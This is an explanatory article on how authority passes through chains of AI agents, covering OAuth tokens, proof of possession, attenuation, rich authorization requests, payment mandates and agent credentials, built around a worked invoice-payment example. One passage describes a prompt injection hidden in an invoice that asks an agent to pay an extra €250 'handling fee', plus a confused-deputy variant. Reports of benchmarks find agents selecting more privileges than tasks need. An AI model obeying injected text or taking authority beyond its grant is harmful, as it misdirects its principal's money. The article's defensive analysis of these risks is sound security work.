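# Delegating authority through chains of AI agents

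## What a chain of delegated authority is

In computer security, delegated authority is permission that one party gives another to act on its behalf within stated limits. Web services have used it for years, for example to let a scheduling app read a person's calendar without her password. AI agents extend this practice. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, to reach a goal someone has set. Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, each of which needs some authority of its own. The result is a delegation chain, a sequence of grants that starts with a principal (the person or organization the agents act for) and ends at the tool or service that carries out the action.

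Security engineers want each step in such a chain to carry no more authority than the step before it. Credentials can enforce this for any limit that can be written into them. But much of what a person means by an instruction is hard to write into a credential, and an agent with a well-written credential can still choose badly among the permitted actions.

Suppose that Alice, who runs a small business, tells her AI assistant: "Pay the approved supplier invoices due this week, up to €2,000 in all." Three invoices are due, to three suppliers she already knows, for €400, €650 and €700, which makes €1,750. The assistant calls an invoice-reading agent, which extracts the amounts and account numbers from the documents, and a payment agent, which calls the bank's payment service. The chain that moves the money runs like this:

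Alice → assistant → payment agent → bank's payment service

A hop is a step in which one party passes authority to the next. Alice authorizes the assistant, the assistant authorizes the payment agent, and the payment agent presents its authority to the bank, which pays or refuses. The invoice-reading agent is on a side branch and needs permission to open three documents, but not to pay anyone.

### Tokens and the services that issue and check them

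Before the bank moves €400, it has to establish who is asking (authentication) and decide whether that party is allowed to make the transfer (authorization). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, points out that an agent acting for a user creates two authentication problems. The service must identify the agent's software, and somebody must have identified the user and recorded what she agreed to delegate. The bank therefore needs to know that the caller is the payment agent and that it is acting for Alice before it decides whether the agent may make this payment for her today.

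Alice could give the assistant her bank password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that many web services use for delegated access, lists the problems with this. The assistant has to store the password, and it can do anything Alice can do as long as the password is valid. Alice can stop it only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses it. A break-in at any of those applications exposes the whole account.

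OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a credential that a service accepts as evidence of what its presenter may do. The assistant sends Alice to the bank's authorization server, which issues access tokens after checking who is asking and what the user has approved. Alice logs in there, so the assistant never sees her password. Once she approves the request, the server issues the assistant a token. Anyone who later requests a payment sends a token with the request, and an enforcement point at the payment service checks both and allows or refuses the payment. Hardt calls Alice the resource owner, the assistant the client and the payment service the resource server.

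Some tokens are only reference numbers that the payment service looks up. Others contain the relevant information themselves, commonly in the format that Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, defines as a set of claims. A claim is a named statement, such as who the user is or when the token expires. The payment agent's token might look like this once decoded:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
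  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "exp": 1791565200,
  "scope": "payments:write",
  "act": { "sub": "payment-agent" }
}
```

The first two claims name the authorization server that issued the token and the service meant to receive it. The "sub" claim names Alice as the subject, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here a Friday afternoon in October 2026. A scope is a label for a class of permitted actions, in this case making payments. The "act" claim names the agent acting for Alice. The authorization server signs all these claims with a private key, and the payment service checks the signature with the matching public key. If the payment agent changed "alice" to another customer's name or extended the expiry by a year, the check would fail.

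The signature protects only what the token contains, and this token omits Alice's €2,000 ceiling and her three suppliers. They would have to be added as constraints, which limit the arguments of a permitted action, for example with a maximum amount or a list of payees.

### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes the simplest way of using a token, in which any party that has the token can use it. If the payment agent writes its bearer token to a debugging log and a contractor copies it from there, the contractor can make payments from Alice's account until the token expires.

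A stricter service requires proof of possession, evidence that whoever presents a token also holds the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies one method. The payment agent generates a pair of keys and keeps one private. When it requests a token, it signs a short proof, and the authorization server ties the token to the agent's public key. The agent signs a new proof for every later request, covering the request's web address and type, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the token. The payment service verifies the proof and confirms that the proof's key matches the one tied to the token. The contractor has the token but not the private key, so the service refuses his request.

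The assistant therefore cannot just forward its own token, because the payment agent could not produce the proofs to go with it. The payment agent needs its own token, and whoever issues it has a natural opportunity to narrow the authority.

Proof of possession does little against an attacker who controls the legitimate holder. Fett and colleagues note that malicious script running inside a browser application can make the application sign valid proofs, and they say DPoP cannot prevent this. A payment agent under someone else's influence is in much the same position, because it has the key and will sign. The standard proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which would normally contain a payment's amount and payee. It relies on the encrypted connection to protect them on the way to the bank.

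### Delegation and impersonation

The bank may well accept the token above even without its "act" claim, but the payment agent would then be impersonating Alice. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An impersonator is indistinguishable from the other party within the rights that the token covers, whereas a delegate keeps its own identity and everyone understands that it is acting as a representative. A JSON Web Token records delegation in the actor ("act") claim. One actor claim can contain another, so the token can also show that the assistant came before the payment agent.

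The bank's log shows the difference. For the second invoice, an impersonation token produces the entry "Alice paid €650 to Supplier B", while a delegation token produces "payment agent, for Alice, paid €650 to Supplier B". If the supplier later complains that the money went to the wrong account, the bank can't tell from the first entry whether Alice or an agent made the payment, or which agent it was. According to South, services today often log an agent's calls exactly like the user's own, and the white paper recommends replacing this practice with explicit delegation. Agents that operate a website through a browser, clicking as a person would, are the hardest to tell apart from their users because they bypass the programming interface where a token would identify them.

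As Jones and colleagues note, an authorization server can limit an impersonation token's scope or duration, or even restrict it to a single use. The actor claim identifies who is acting but doesn't limit what they can do, so a token that names the payment agent could still permit every payment Alice can make. A designer therefore has to narrow the chain's authority as well as record who acted.

### The attenuation rule

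Attenuation means passing on authority that is equal to or narrower than one's own. If *A*ᵢ is the set of actions that the holder at hop *i* can get the service to carry out, the rule for every hop is

*A*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ᵢ

The receiving party can do only what the granting party could already do. The table shows the authority the assistant holds and two grants it might try to pass to the payment agent on Friday morning.

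| Grant | Payees | Total | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held by the assistant | the three suppliers | €2,000 | Friday, 17:00 |
| Passed on, rule satisfied | the three suppliers | €1,750 | Friday, 11:00 |
| Passed on, rule broken | any payee | €500 | Friday, 11:00 |

The last grant gives a quarter of the money and a few hours less time, but it also allows a payment of €250 to a stranger, which the assistant had no authority to make. A grant breaks the rule if it is wider in any dimension, however much narrower it is in the others, so a check has to compare every dimension.

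One way to guarantee the rule is to compute each grant as an intersection. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, a preprint by an independent researcher, defines the scope *S* of the agent *p*ᵢ as

*S*(*p*ᵢ) = *S*(*p*ᵢ₋₁) ⊓ *S*role(*p*ᵢ)

that is, the previous party's scope combined with whatever the agent's role allows. The combination keeps only the resources, action types and classes of data that both sides permit, and it adds together the prohibitions of both. Infrastructure outside the agents does the calculation. Applied to the broken grant in the table, "any payee" combined with "the three suppliers" gives the three suppliers, and the excess disappears whether or not the assistant meant to pass it on.

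The rule lets an agent pass on authority equal to its own, which makes it weaker than it may sound. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a test system on what they regard as common practice, in which the main agent passes one broad bearer token unchanged to every sub-agent and tool. This satisfies the rule because authority never widens. Yet a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 possible actions in their synthetic environment. When an intermediary cut each grant down to the sub-task, the average number of reachable actions fell to 1.5 across 2,000 random scenarios. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, and the contrast follows almost directly from how they set up the two systems. The figures therefore illustrate the problem more than they measure it in real deployments, but the point about equality doesn't depend on them. Attenuation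 needs to be combined with the older principle of least privilege, under which each agent gets only the authority its part of the task requires.

Credentials whose permissions can only be narrowed are much older than AI agents. From the 1960s on, operating-system researchers developed capabilities, unforgeable tokens that let whoever holds them use a resource. In the 1990s, SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) applied a related idea to certificates that grant permissions to cryptographic keys. Macaroons, introduced in 2014, and the later Biscuit format applied it to web services. South suggests macaroons and Biscuit for loosely connected networks of agents because a holder can narrow such a token's permissions without contacting its issuer. For centrally managed systems, the white paper suggests token exchange, the OAuth procedure for trading one token for another.

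### Why agents strain these arrangements

South notes that an agent that calls a bank is in many respects an ordinary client application, and judges that existing OAuth practice works well where a single organization controls the services and the user is present. The developer of a payroll program writes its steps in advance, so an engineer can tell which permissions it will need, and each button its user presses has a fixed effect. But an agent's sequence of calls, as Muruaga describes it, emerges while the agent runs, which makes its permissions harder to specify in advance. Alice's assistant may find that an invoice lacks an account number and decide to search her email for it or write to the supplier, though her instruction mentioned neither action. Permitting everything the assistant might need violates least privilege, while asking Alice each time produces so many requests that, as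 South warns, people start approving them by reflex.

The assistant also has to read text written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, where an agent follows text placed in its input as if it were an instruction from its principal. For example, the €650 invoice might contain an instruction, in pale grey type, for any system that processes it to send a further €250 "handling fee" to a certain account. The invoice-reading agent could copy this into its summary, and the payment agent could then send the money. Alice's instruction and the supplier's both reach the language model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which one has authority.

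The fee brings the total to exactly €2,000, so a ceiling on the total lets it through. A list of permitted payees stops it if the enforcement point checks the payment against the list. Telling the model to check the payees is a much weaker safeguard because, as Muruaga argues, an agent can ignore such a rule and injected text can override it. Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything the model produces, and they call a system well governed only if the agent still cannot exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it. An attack that stays within that authority is harder to stop. If the hidden line had asked for an extra €250 for Supplier B, a payee on Alice's list, the payment agent would have become a confused deputy, a program that one party induces to misuse authority another party gave it.

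Agents can also create other agents. The payment agent might start a separate helper for each invoice, and the bank would then receive a request from a program that did not exist when Alice gave her instructions. To trust the request, the bank has to verify the whole chain of delegation back to her. Common tools for building agents give little help with this. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted scenario in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorization specification of the Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools. The three frameworks had no built-in authorization, and none is presented as having it. The protocol ties each token to a single server but does not narrow authority from one agent to the next, so whoever builds Alice's assistant has to add that restriction.

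## Writing the user's instruction as permissions

Before a credential can limit the assistant, someone has to turn Alice's sentence into permissions that specify which tool the assistant may call, with which arguments, and until when. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a request like "triage these tickets" expresses a goal, whereas a service needs what the paper calls an authorization envelope, a structured record of the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of delegation. Alice's instruction is more precise than many. For example, "Handle my travel", from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket.

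### Alice's sentence, clause by clause

| Alice's words | Possible permission | What she left open |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay" | Use of the bank's payment tool | Whether the assistant may also cancel a payment |
| "supplier" | A list of three account numbers | Whether a supplier's new account counts |
| "this week" | An expiry, Friday at 17:00 | Whether a payment may go out on Saturday |
| "up to €2,000 in all" | A running total across payments | Which invoices to pay first if they exceed the total |
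| "approved" | A lookup in her accounting records | Whether she means approved invoices or approved suppliers |
| "due" | A lookup of each invoice's due date | Whether to include overdue invoices |

Whoever writes the grant has to guess some of its terms. "This week" describes when the invoices fall due, and Alice never said when the assistant's authority should end, so a Friday expiry is a sensible inference by the grant's writer.

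The bank can check the payee, amount and time, and it can enforce the ceiling if it keeps a running total. It can't check "approved" or "due", because those facts are in Alice's accounting system. Someone could look them up on Monday and write three specific payments into the grant. But if Alice withdraws her approval of Supplier B's invoice on Thursday because the goods arrived damaged, the grant still allows the payment. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes this as a general limit of permission checks, which can allow a call even after the evidence that justified it is out of date.

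### The same grant in three forms

The simplest grant is the scope "payments:write", which permits payments of any amount to any payee until the token expires. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator (the tool, here a transfer) from an operation (the tool together with its arguments, such as €650 to Supplier B). OAuth scopes cover only operators. In the paper's simulations, scope-based authorization allowed every call that used the right tool but changed the amount or the recipient. This follows directly from how scopes work, but it shows how much a hijacked agent could change without being blocked.

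Sharma and colleagues argue that the bank can't solve the problem by defining narrower scopes, such as "payments:up-to-500". A separate label for every combination of payee and amount would produce an enormous number of labels, and some amounts aren't known yet when the user gives permission. If Alice asked her assistant to transfer a quarter of her balance, nobody could write the figure into a scope beforehand.

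Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396, uses a structured object instead of a label. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant as an example of what a scope cannot specify. An object for Alice's second invoice might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
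  "locations": ["https://payments.bank.example"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "650.00" },
  "creditorName": "Supplier B",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(Supplier B's account)" }
}
```

The assistant sends the bank's authorization server three of these objects, one per invoice. The server shows Alice the details and asks for her consent. If she agrees, the server attaches the objects to the token, and the payment service checks each payment against them. The server can also add details that Alice supplies, such as which account to pay from.

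The bank decides which fields such an object may contain. It could offer a type with a list of payees and a maximum amount, so nobody would need to know the exact amounts in advance. But the assistant can't add fields of its own, because the standard requires the server to refuse an object with a field it doesn't recognize.

Putting several values in one object can also grant more than the user intended. In the standard's common fields, every value in one list combines with every value in the others, so a request to read and write contacts and photos covers all four combinations. If a bank treated payees and amounts this way, a single object listing Alice's three suppliers and three amounts would allow nine pairings, including €700 to the supplier she owes €400. Three separate objects, each with one supplier and one amount, avoid this. Each bank also gives the fields its own meaning, so,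 as Lodderstedt and colleagues note, there is no standard way to tell whether one object grants more than another. This makes it harder to check attenuation at later hops.

Another option is to constrain the arguments of the tool. Progent, a system that *Trust Is Not a Score* describes, uses rules about tool names and arguments and checks every call against them with a deterministic procedure, so no model has to judge the call. A rule for Alice might be:

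```
allow create_payment if
  payee_account in [Supplier A, Supplier B, Supplier C]
  and currency == "EUR"
  and amount <= 2000
  and time <= Friday 17:00
```

The table shows what each form would let through before Friday's deadline, assuming that Alice approved three RAR objects with exact amounts.

| Attempted payment | Scope "payments:write" | Three RAR objects | Argument rule |
|---|---|---|---|
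| €650 to Supplier B, as invoiced | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| €250 to a stranger | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| €900 to Supplier B | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| €650 to Supplier B a second time | Allowed | Depends on whether the bank treats the object as used up | Allowed |
| €650 to Supplier B after Alice withdraws approval | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The RAR objects are the tightest because whoever wrote them had already read the invoices. Alice's software could write the argument rule on Monday, before anyone opens an invoice, but the rule leaves more room for error. It also checks one call at a time, so it would allow three payments of €2,000 each unless something keeps a running total. Even with a total, a ceiling is looser than the instruction behind it. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a user asks an agent with a $500 spending limit to pay $100, and the limit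 doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499.

They also object that RAR needs a separate grant for each call, so the user ends up confirming every step. This is a small problem for Alice, since one request can contain all three objects and she can approve them on one screen. The objection is stronger for a task in which each amount depends on the result of the previous call.

It also matters where the check runs. Progent checks the agent's tool calls at the tool interface, while a RAR object reaches the bank with the token. If Alice's software uses the argument rule but holds a bank token with the plain "payments:write" scope, an attacker who obtains a usable token can call the bank directly and bypass the rule.

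### Translating plain language into rules

Most people won't write these permissions by hand. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model write the first draft, as part of a wider scheme for agent credentials. The user describes the limits in ordinary words, and the model converts them into structured rules in whatever policy language the service uses. The user then reviews the rules, makes any corrections and finalizes them, and conventional software enforces them. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent read and write the directories for "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. The model lists the project's directories and adds an explicit denial for a folder called "financials2023".

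The proposal separates task scoping, which limits the actions or workflows an agent may carry out, from resource scoping, which limits the data and tools it may use. South, Marro and colleagues recommend structured rules mainly for resources, because a person can list resources and ordinary software can enforce the list. Natural language can still guide the model on the task. In Alice's case, the three supplier accounts are resources, and "pay the invoices that are approved and due" is the task. The model can't pay a fourth account, even if it misunderstands the task or an attacker deceives it.

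Alice's review is a weaker safeguard than it looks. According to the paper, users may miss subtle translation errors, and longer policies are harder to compare with the original words. A prompt injection could also cause the translating model to write a broader policy than the user asked for. Alice would probably notice a supplier she doesn't know, but she could easily miss that the policy has no rule for the word "approved".

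A mistake in translating the instruction into permissions affects every later hop. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that a model may choose the scope of a grant, while cryptography only prevents later agents from widening it. If the translation turns "supplier" into "any payee", the assistant can pass "any payee" to the payment agent without breaking the attenuation rule.

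### How accurately models write permissions

South, Marro and colleagues left the reliability of the translation to future work, and several teams have since measured parts of it. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude to translate 372 access rules from plain English into Rego, the language of the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent. With a single prompt, Claude produced a correct policy for 15.3% of the rules. The share rose to 50.3% with a pipeline that first extracted the parts of each rule, checked them against a list of valid terms, and then tested and repaired the code.

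The single-prompt figure is low mainly because the model returned usable code for only 77 of the 372 rules. On those 77, the single prompt was right 74.0% of the time and the pipeline 90.9%. Some of the errors in the finished code were harder to notice than a missing policy. The model turned bans into code with no active rule to deny the action, dropped conditions, and widened references to one person, such as "the assigned nurse", to everyone with that role. Of nine rules that depended on a status such as "pending", the single prompt omitted the condition in four and the pipeline in none. Nine is a small sample, but "approved" is the same kind of condition, and a policy without it still compiles and runs.

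"Correct" in this experiment means that the code compiled, met style rules and passed automated tests. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say this is not full equivalence to the intended policy. The pipeline generates the code and its tests from the same extracted parts, so an error in extracting a rule can appear in both.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) examines an easier problem, predicting which of 15 permissions a task needs from a description of it. The dataset has 600 synthetic tasks from an invented company, 100 of them reserved for testing. Given six worked examples, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, granted at least one unnecessary permission on 42% of the test tasks and withheld a necessary one on 11%. RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model that Noyan trained for the purpose, granted too much on 23%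 and too little on 21%.

Making the models more cautious reduced one error and increased the other. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a usable system should withhold necessary permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks need) of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six threshold settings tested. The permissions were also broad, such as reading a database or sending external email. Predicting that Alice's task needs the payment tool would not determine which payees and amounts to allow.

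A system can do better when it has a fixed catalogue of tools to search. *CAPMAS* (2026) trained a text encoder to match requests with tool descriptions. It reports perfectly retrieving the bundle of privileges a task needed about 91% of the time, while selecting at most 10 of 3,176 tools. In the test, the system knew the catalogue in advance and only the users' requests were new. This setup fits a company with a stable set of internal services better than an assistant that encounters unfamiliar ones.

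Larger models have not removed the problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) summarizes an earlier study in which frontier models withheld access that a task needed and granted access it didn't need. *Trust Is Not a Score* reports the study's conclusion that the problem isn't that models are too strict or too lenient overall. A model that makes both mistakes on one task needs to understand the task better, and a general instruction to be careful won't help it do that.

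The *FORTIS* benchmark (2026) counts an agent as over-privileged when it selects a more powerful skill than the task requires, or tools outside the minimum set. According to Tu and Tu, its tests of ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, found substantial over-privilege, with more errors when requests were incomplete or emphasized convenience. People's instructions often have these features.

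### What a user signs in a payment mandate

A correct set of rules is more useful if the seller and the payment provider can verify that the user approved it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets them do this for purchases by shopping agents, with signed documents called mandates. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two types. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods on particular terms. A Payment Mandate shows the payment side that the agent may pay for that checkout. Each can be open, containing constraints on a future purchase, or closed, referring to one finished purchase. Descriptions that mention Intent and Cart mandates refer to version 0.1, according to the documentation for FARIGATE, a tool that verifies agent payments.

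Suppose Supplier A takes payment through an online checkout that supports AP2. If Alice is present, the assistant first obtains a checkout for €400 that the supplier has signed. It then sends the proposed mandates to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model. Alice sees the finished purchase there and signs the closed mandates. A hash of the checkout ties her payment to that purchase, so the assistant can't use her approval for a different one. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can carry these mandates, also requires the Checkout Mandate to include the merchant's signature on its terms.

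If Alice won't be there when the assistant buys, she signs open mandates in advance. They might limit the purchase to Supplier A and a maximum of €400. They also contain the assistant's public key, so another agent can't use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. Once the checkout exists, the assistant signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the provider of the payment credential then use ordinary code to check that the purchase meets Alice's constraints.

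Her signature proves that she approved the constraints, but they may still misstate what she wanted. The shopping agent writes the content of the mandates, and the specification doesn't cover how it works out the user's wishes, so all the translation errors described above can recur. To stop an agent from approving several purchases with one open mandate, AP2 forbids it to present another until it has a receipt showing that the last one was rejected. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the same specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. Version 0.2 also leaves delegation between shopping agents out of scope, so it gives Alice's assistant no rules for passing a mandate to the payment agent.

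### Approving once or approving every action

AP2's two modes reflect a more general choice. Alice can approve a set of limits in advance, or she can approve each action when its details are known. Approving each action lets her see the actual payee and amount, but frequent requests lead people to approve by reflex, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

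Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the roughly 93% that Tu and Tu cite from an earlier Anthropic report. This rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

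The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they might have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the setting was the same throughout.

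Frequent prompts also lead people to grant broad permission in advance. Anthropic found that about half of active users of the agent's command-line version had written rules to pre-approve shell commands, and many of those rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. If Alice had to confirm every document the assistant opened and every supplier record it looked up, she might well end up granting something close to "payments:write".

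People seem to examine plans more carefully. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. They probably rejected some of them because they preferred a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans. Still, it suggests that Alice would do better with one screen listing three payees with their amounts and account numbers than with thirty separate prompts. South, Marro and colleagues suggest letting written rules settle routine requests and asking the user only about those that no rule explicitly allows or forbids.

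Software could also try to predict the user's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicted people's permission choices with 94.4% accuracy when its confidence was high. For people with no permission history, accuracy was 66.9%, and one to four earlier choices raised it by 10.8%. The paper's user study found that people still grant agents more access than necessary, so a system that learns from their decisions may learn to grant too much access.

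### When the grant is too narrow

An approval given in advance has to cover steps the agent hasn't planned yet. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) suggests reusing existing access rules instead of listing every operation. For example, an employee's assistant could inherit her access to documents. This saves work and prevents many refusals, but it also lets the assistant read every document she can, whatever the task.

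Narrow grants also have drawbacks. When Noyan's trained classifier withheld a necessary permission, as it did on 21% of the test tasks, the task would fail or the agent would have to interrupt the user with another request. Isolating an agent in a restricted environment also creates extra work because, as Anthropic says, someone must configure each new capability. Every refusal gives people another reason to choose a broader grant next time.

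If Supplier C's €700 invoice gives a new bank account, the RAR object and the argument rule both block the payment because the account isn't on Alice's list. This saves Alice €700 if a fraudster altered the invoice, but delays a legitimate payment if the supplier has changed banks. The bank can't tell from the request which has happened, so somebody has to check.

A more informative refusal would help. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes letting clients discover which RAR types a service supports and learn when a grant was insufficient. In a February version, the service can return an object for the client to use directly in its next authorization request, so the assistant could ask for exactly the missing permission. For the changed account, though, Alice would need to see the new number and check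 it with the supplier before agreeing, because otherwise the procedure would help the fraudster.

Writing part of the grant after the plan exists avoids many of these refusals. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a main agent to write permissions for its sub-agents after dividing up a task. In its case study, three sub-agents examined satellite images, survey data and a legal text to judge whether a boundary had changed. The trained model gave each one narrower access to tools and files than the untrained model did, and the task still succeeded. One chosen case is weak evidence that this works in general, but planning before granting all the permissions makes sense for Alice too. She could first let the assistant read the invoices and look up their status, then approve three exact payments once it has the amounts. She would have to be available for the second approval. If she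 isn't, the assistant needs a list of payees and a payment limit with some room to spare.

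## Giving the first agent its own credential

Alice's permissions have no effect until a credential connects them to her and to the assistant. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, describes a model called the Triangle of Trust, which requires separate evidence for each of three relationships: Alice and the assistant, the assistant and the bank, and Alice and the bank. If Alice logs in to her bank in the usual way, the bank can identify her but learns nothing about the assistant.

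OAuth's authorization code grant can supply the missing evidence. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend it whenever a user delegates authority to an agent. Their text is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), written by engineers from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. For Alice's assistant, the steps are:

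1. The assistant sends Alice's browser to the bank's authorization server with a request that contains the assistant's identifier and the permissions it wants.
2. Alice logs in, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing.
3. The server shows her the request, and she approves it.
4. The server passes a short-lived authorization code to the assistant by way of her browser.
5. The assistant sends the code directly to the server and uses its private key to prove that it is the software named in the request.
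6. The server issues an access token that names both Alice and the assistant.

The code travels through Alice's browser, where malicious software could copy it, but a thief can't redeem it without the assistant's key. In the finished token, a claim called "client_id" identifies the assistant.

The server must know in advance which public key belongs to the assistant. The assistant's developer can register the key with the bank, or publish it at a web address that also serves as the assistant's identifier.

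### Shared keys and borrowed tokens

A developer might save time by using an API key instead, a fixed string that a service gives to a developer, whose software sends it with every request. If the assistant's vendor uses one key for all its customers, the bank can't tell Alice's assistant from anyone else's. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents. The keys carry no identity, work for anyone who copies them, and tend to stay in use for a long time because they are awkward to replace.

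*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard for agent identity, recommends authenticating agents with key pairs rather than shared secrets. The server then stores only the public key, so an attacker who breaks into the server can't pose as the agent.

The assistant could also borrow the token that Alice's own banking app uses. That is impersonation, and the bank's log would show only Alice.

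| Credential | Whom the bank can identify | What a thief can do with a copy | Who loses access if the bank cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key shared by the vendor's customers | The vendor | Use it until someone replaces the key | All the vendor's customers |
| Alice's own token | Alice | Act as Alice until it expires | Alice and the assistant |
| Token issued to the assistant for Alice | Alice and the assistant | Nothing, if the bank requires proof of possession | The assistant |

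*AI Identity* argues that unmodified OAuth forces agents to use either a borrowed token or a broad static key. That claim seems too strong for Alice's assistant, because the standard grant already identifies the assistant if it registers as its own client. The argument fits better when one application hosts many agents, because the token then identifies the application but not the agent inside it.

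The OpenID Foundation's white paper of October 2025 recommends explicit delegation, which would name the agent as well as the user. According to *AI Identity*, in the foundation's "on-behalf-of" procedure the agent presents its own credential together with the user's token, and the authorization server issues a new token with an actor claim identifying the agent.

### Three tokens that refer to one another

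*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, discussed in the previous section for its proposal to translate plain language into permissions, also describes a scheme for agent credentials. The scheme builds on OpenID Connect, the login standard that lets a person sign in to one website with an account from another company, such as Google. That company, called the OpenID Provider, vouches for the user's identity.

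Alice logs in to her OpenID Provider and registers the assistant there, or the assistant's vendor registers it in the background during setup. She then issues a delegation token that authorizes the assistant to act for her. The assistant now has three tokens to show.

| Token | What it contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about Alice, as in an ordinary login | The OpenID Provider |
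| Agent-ID token | An identifier for the assistant and, optionally, its documentation, capabilities, limitations and links to other AI systems | Not stated |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the limits on the assistant's authority and the conditions under which the token is valid | Alice |

The assistant's registration suggests that the OpenID Provider would vouch for the Agent-ID token too, but the description of the scheme leaves this open. The delegation token can also summarize the agent's goal, so that a service can direct the agent to the right place, and give an address where the service can log what the agent does. With invented field names, Alice's might look like this:

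```
{
  "user_token_hash": "(hash of Alice's ID token)",
  "agent_token_hash": "(hash of the Agent-ID token)",
  "goal": "Pay approved supplier invoices due this week",
  "limits": {
    "payees": ["Supplier A", "Supplier B", "Supplier C"],
    "total": "EUR 2000"
  },
  "exp": 1791565200,
  "revocation": "https://id.example/status/7731"
}
```

A service that receives the three tokens has to check them together. It verifies the provider's signature on Alice's ID token and confirms that the Agent-ID token is genuine. It then verifies Alice's signature on the delegation token, hashes the other two tokens, and compares the results with the hashes she signed. If a different agent swapped in its own Agent-ID token, the hashes wouldn't match. Finally, the service checks that the delegation is still valid and that the request falls within its limits.

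The main difference from ordinary OAuth is Alice's signature. When the bank's authorization server signs a token, everyone else has to trust the server that Alice agreed. Under this scheme, any service that trusts her OpenID Provider can check her agreement directly, which would help if the assistant also had to deal with her suppliers. But Alice needs a signing key, which most people would leave to software on a phone or laptop. South, Marro and colleagues want the signature to ensure that the user knowingly granted the privileges, but a user could still sign without thinking.

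Someone who copied all three tokens could still present them just as the assistant does, unless the service also required proof of possession.

### The case for the scheme, and its costs

According to South, Marro and colleagues, a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the necessary permissions. One of their examples shows why a service might also want to know an agent's limitations. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it access to every record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can only process text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a routine caveat that the physician overlooks. If the agent's credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person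 to review the video.

They also give a legal reason. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for what an agent does if a reasonable outsider would think the agent had permission, even if the principal never gave it. It is unclear how courts will apply this to AI agents. With a verifiable delegation, a supplier could check whether Alice's assistant may agree to new payment terms instead of judging by appearances.

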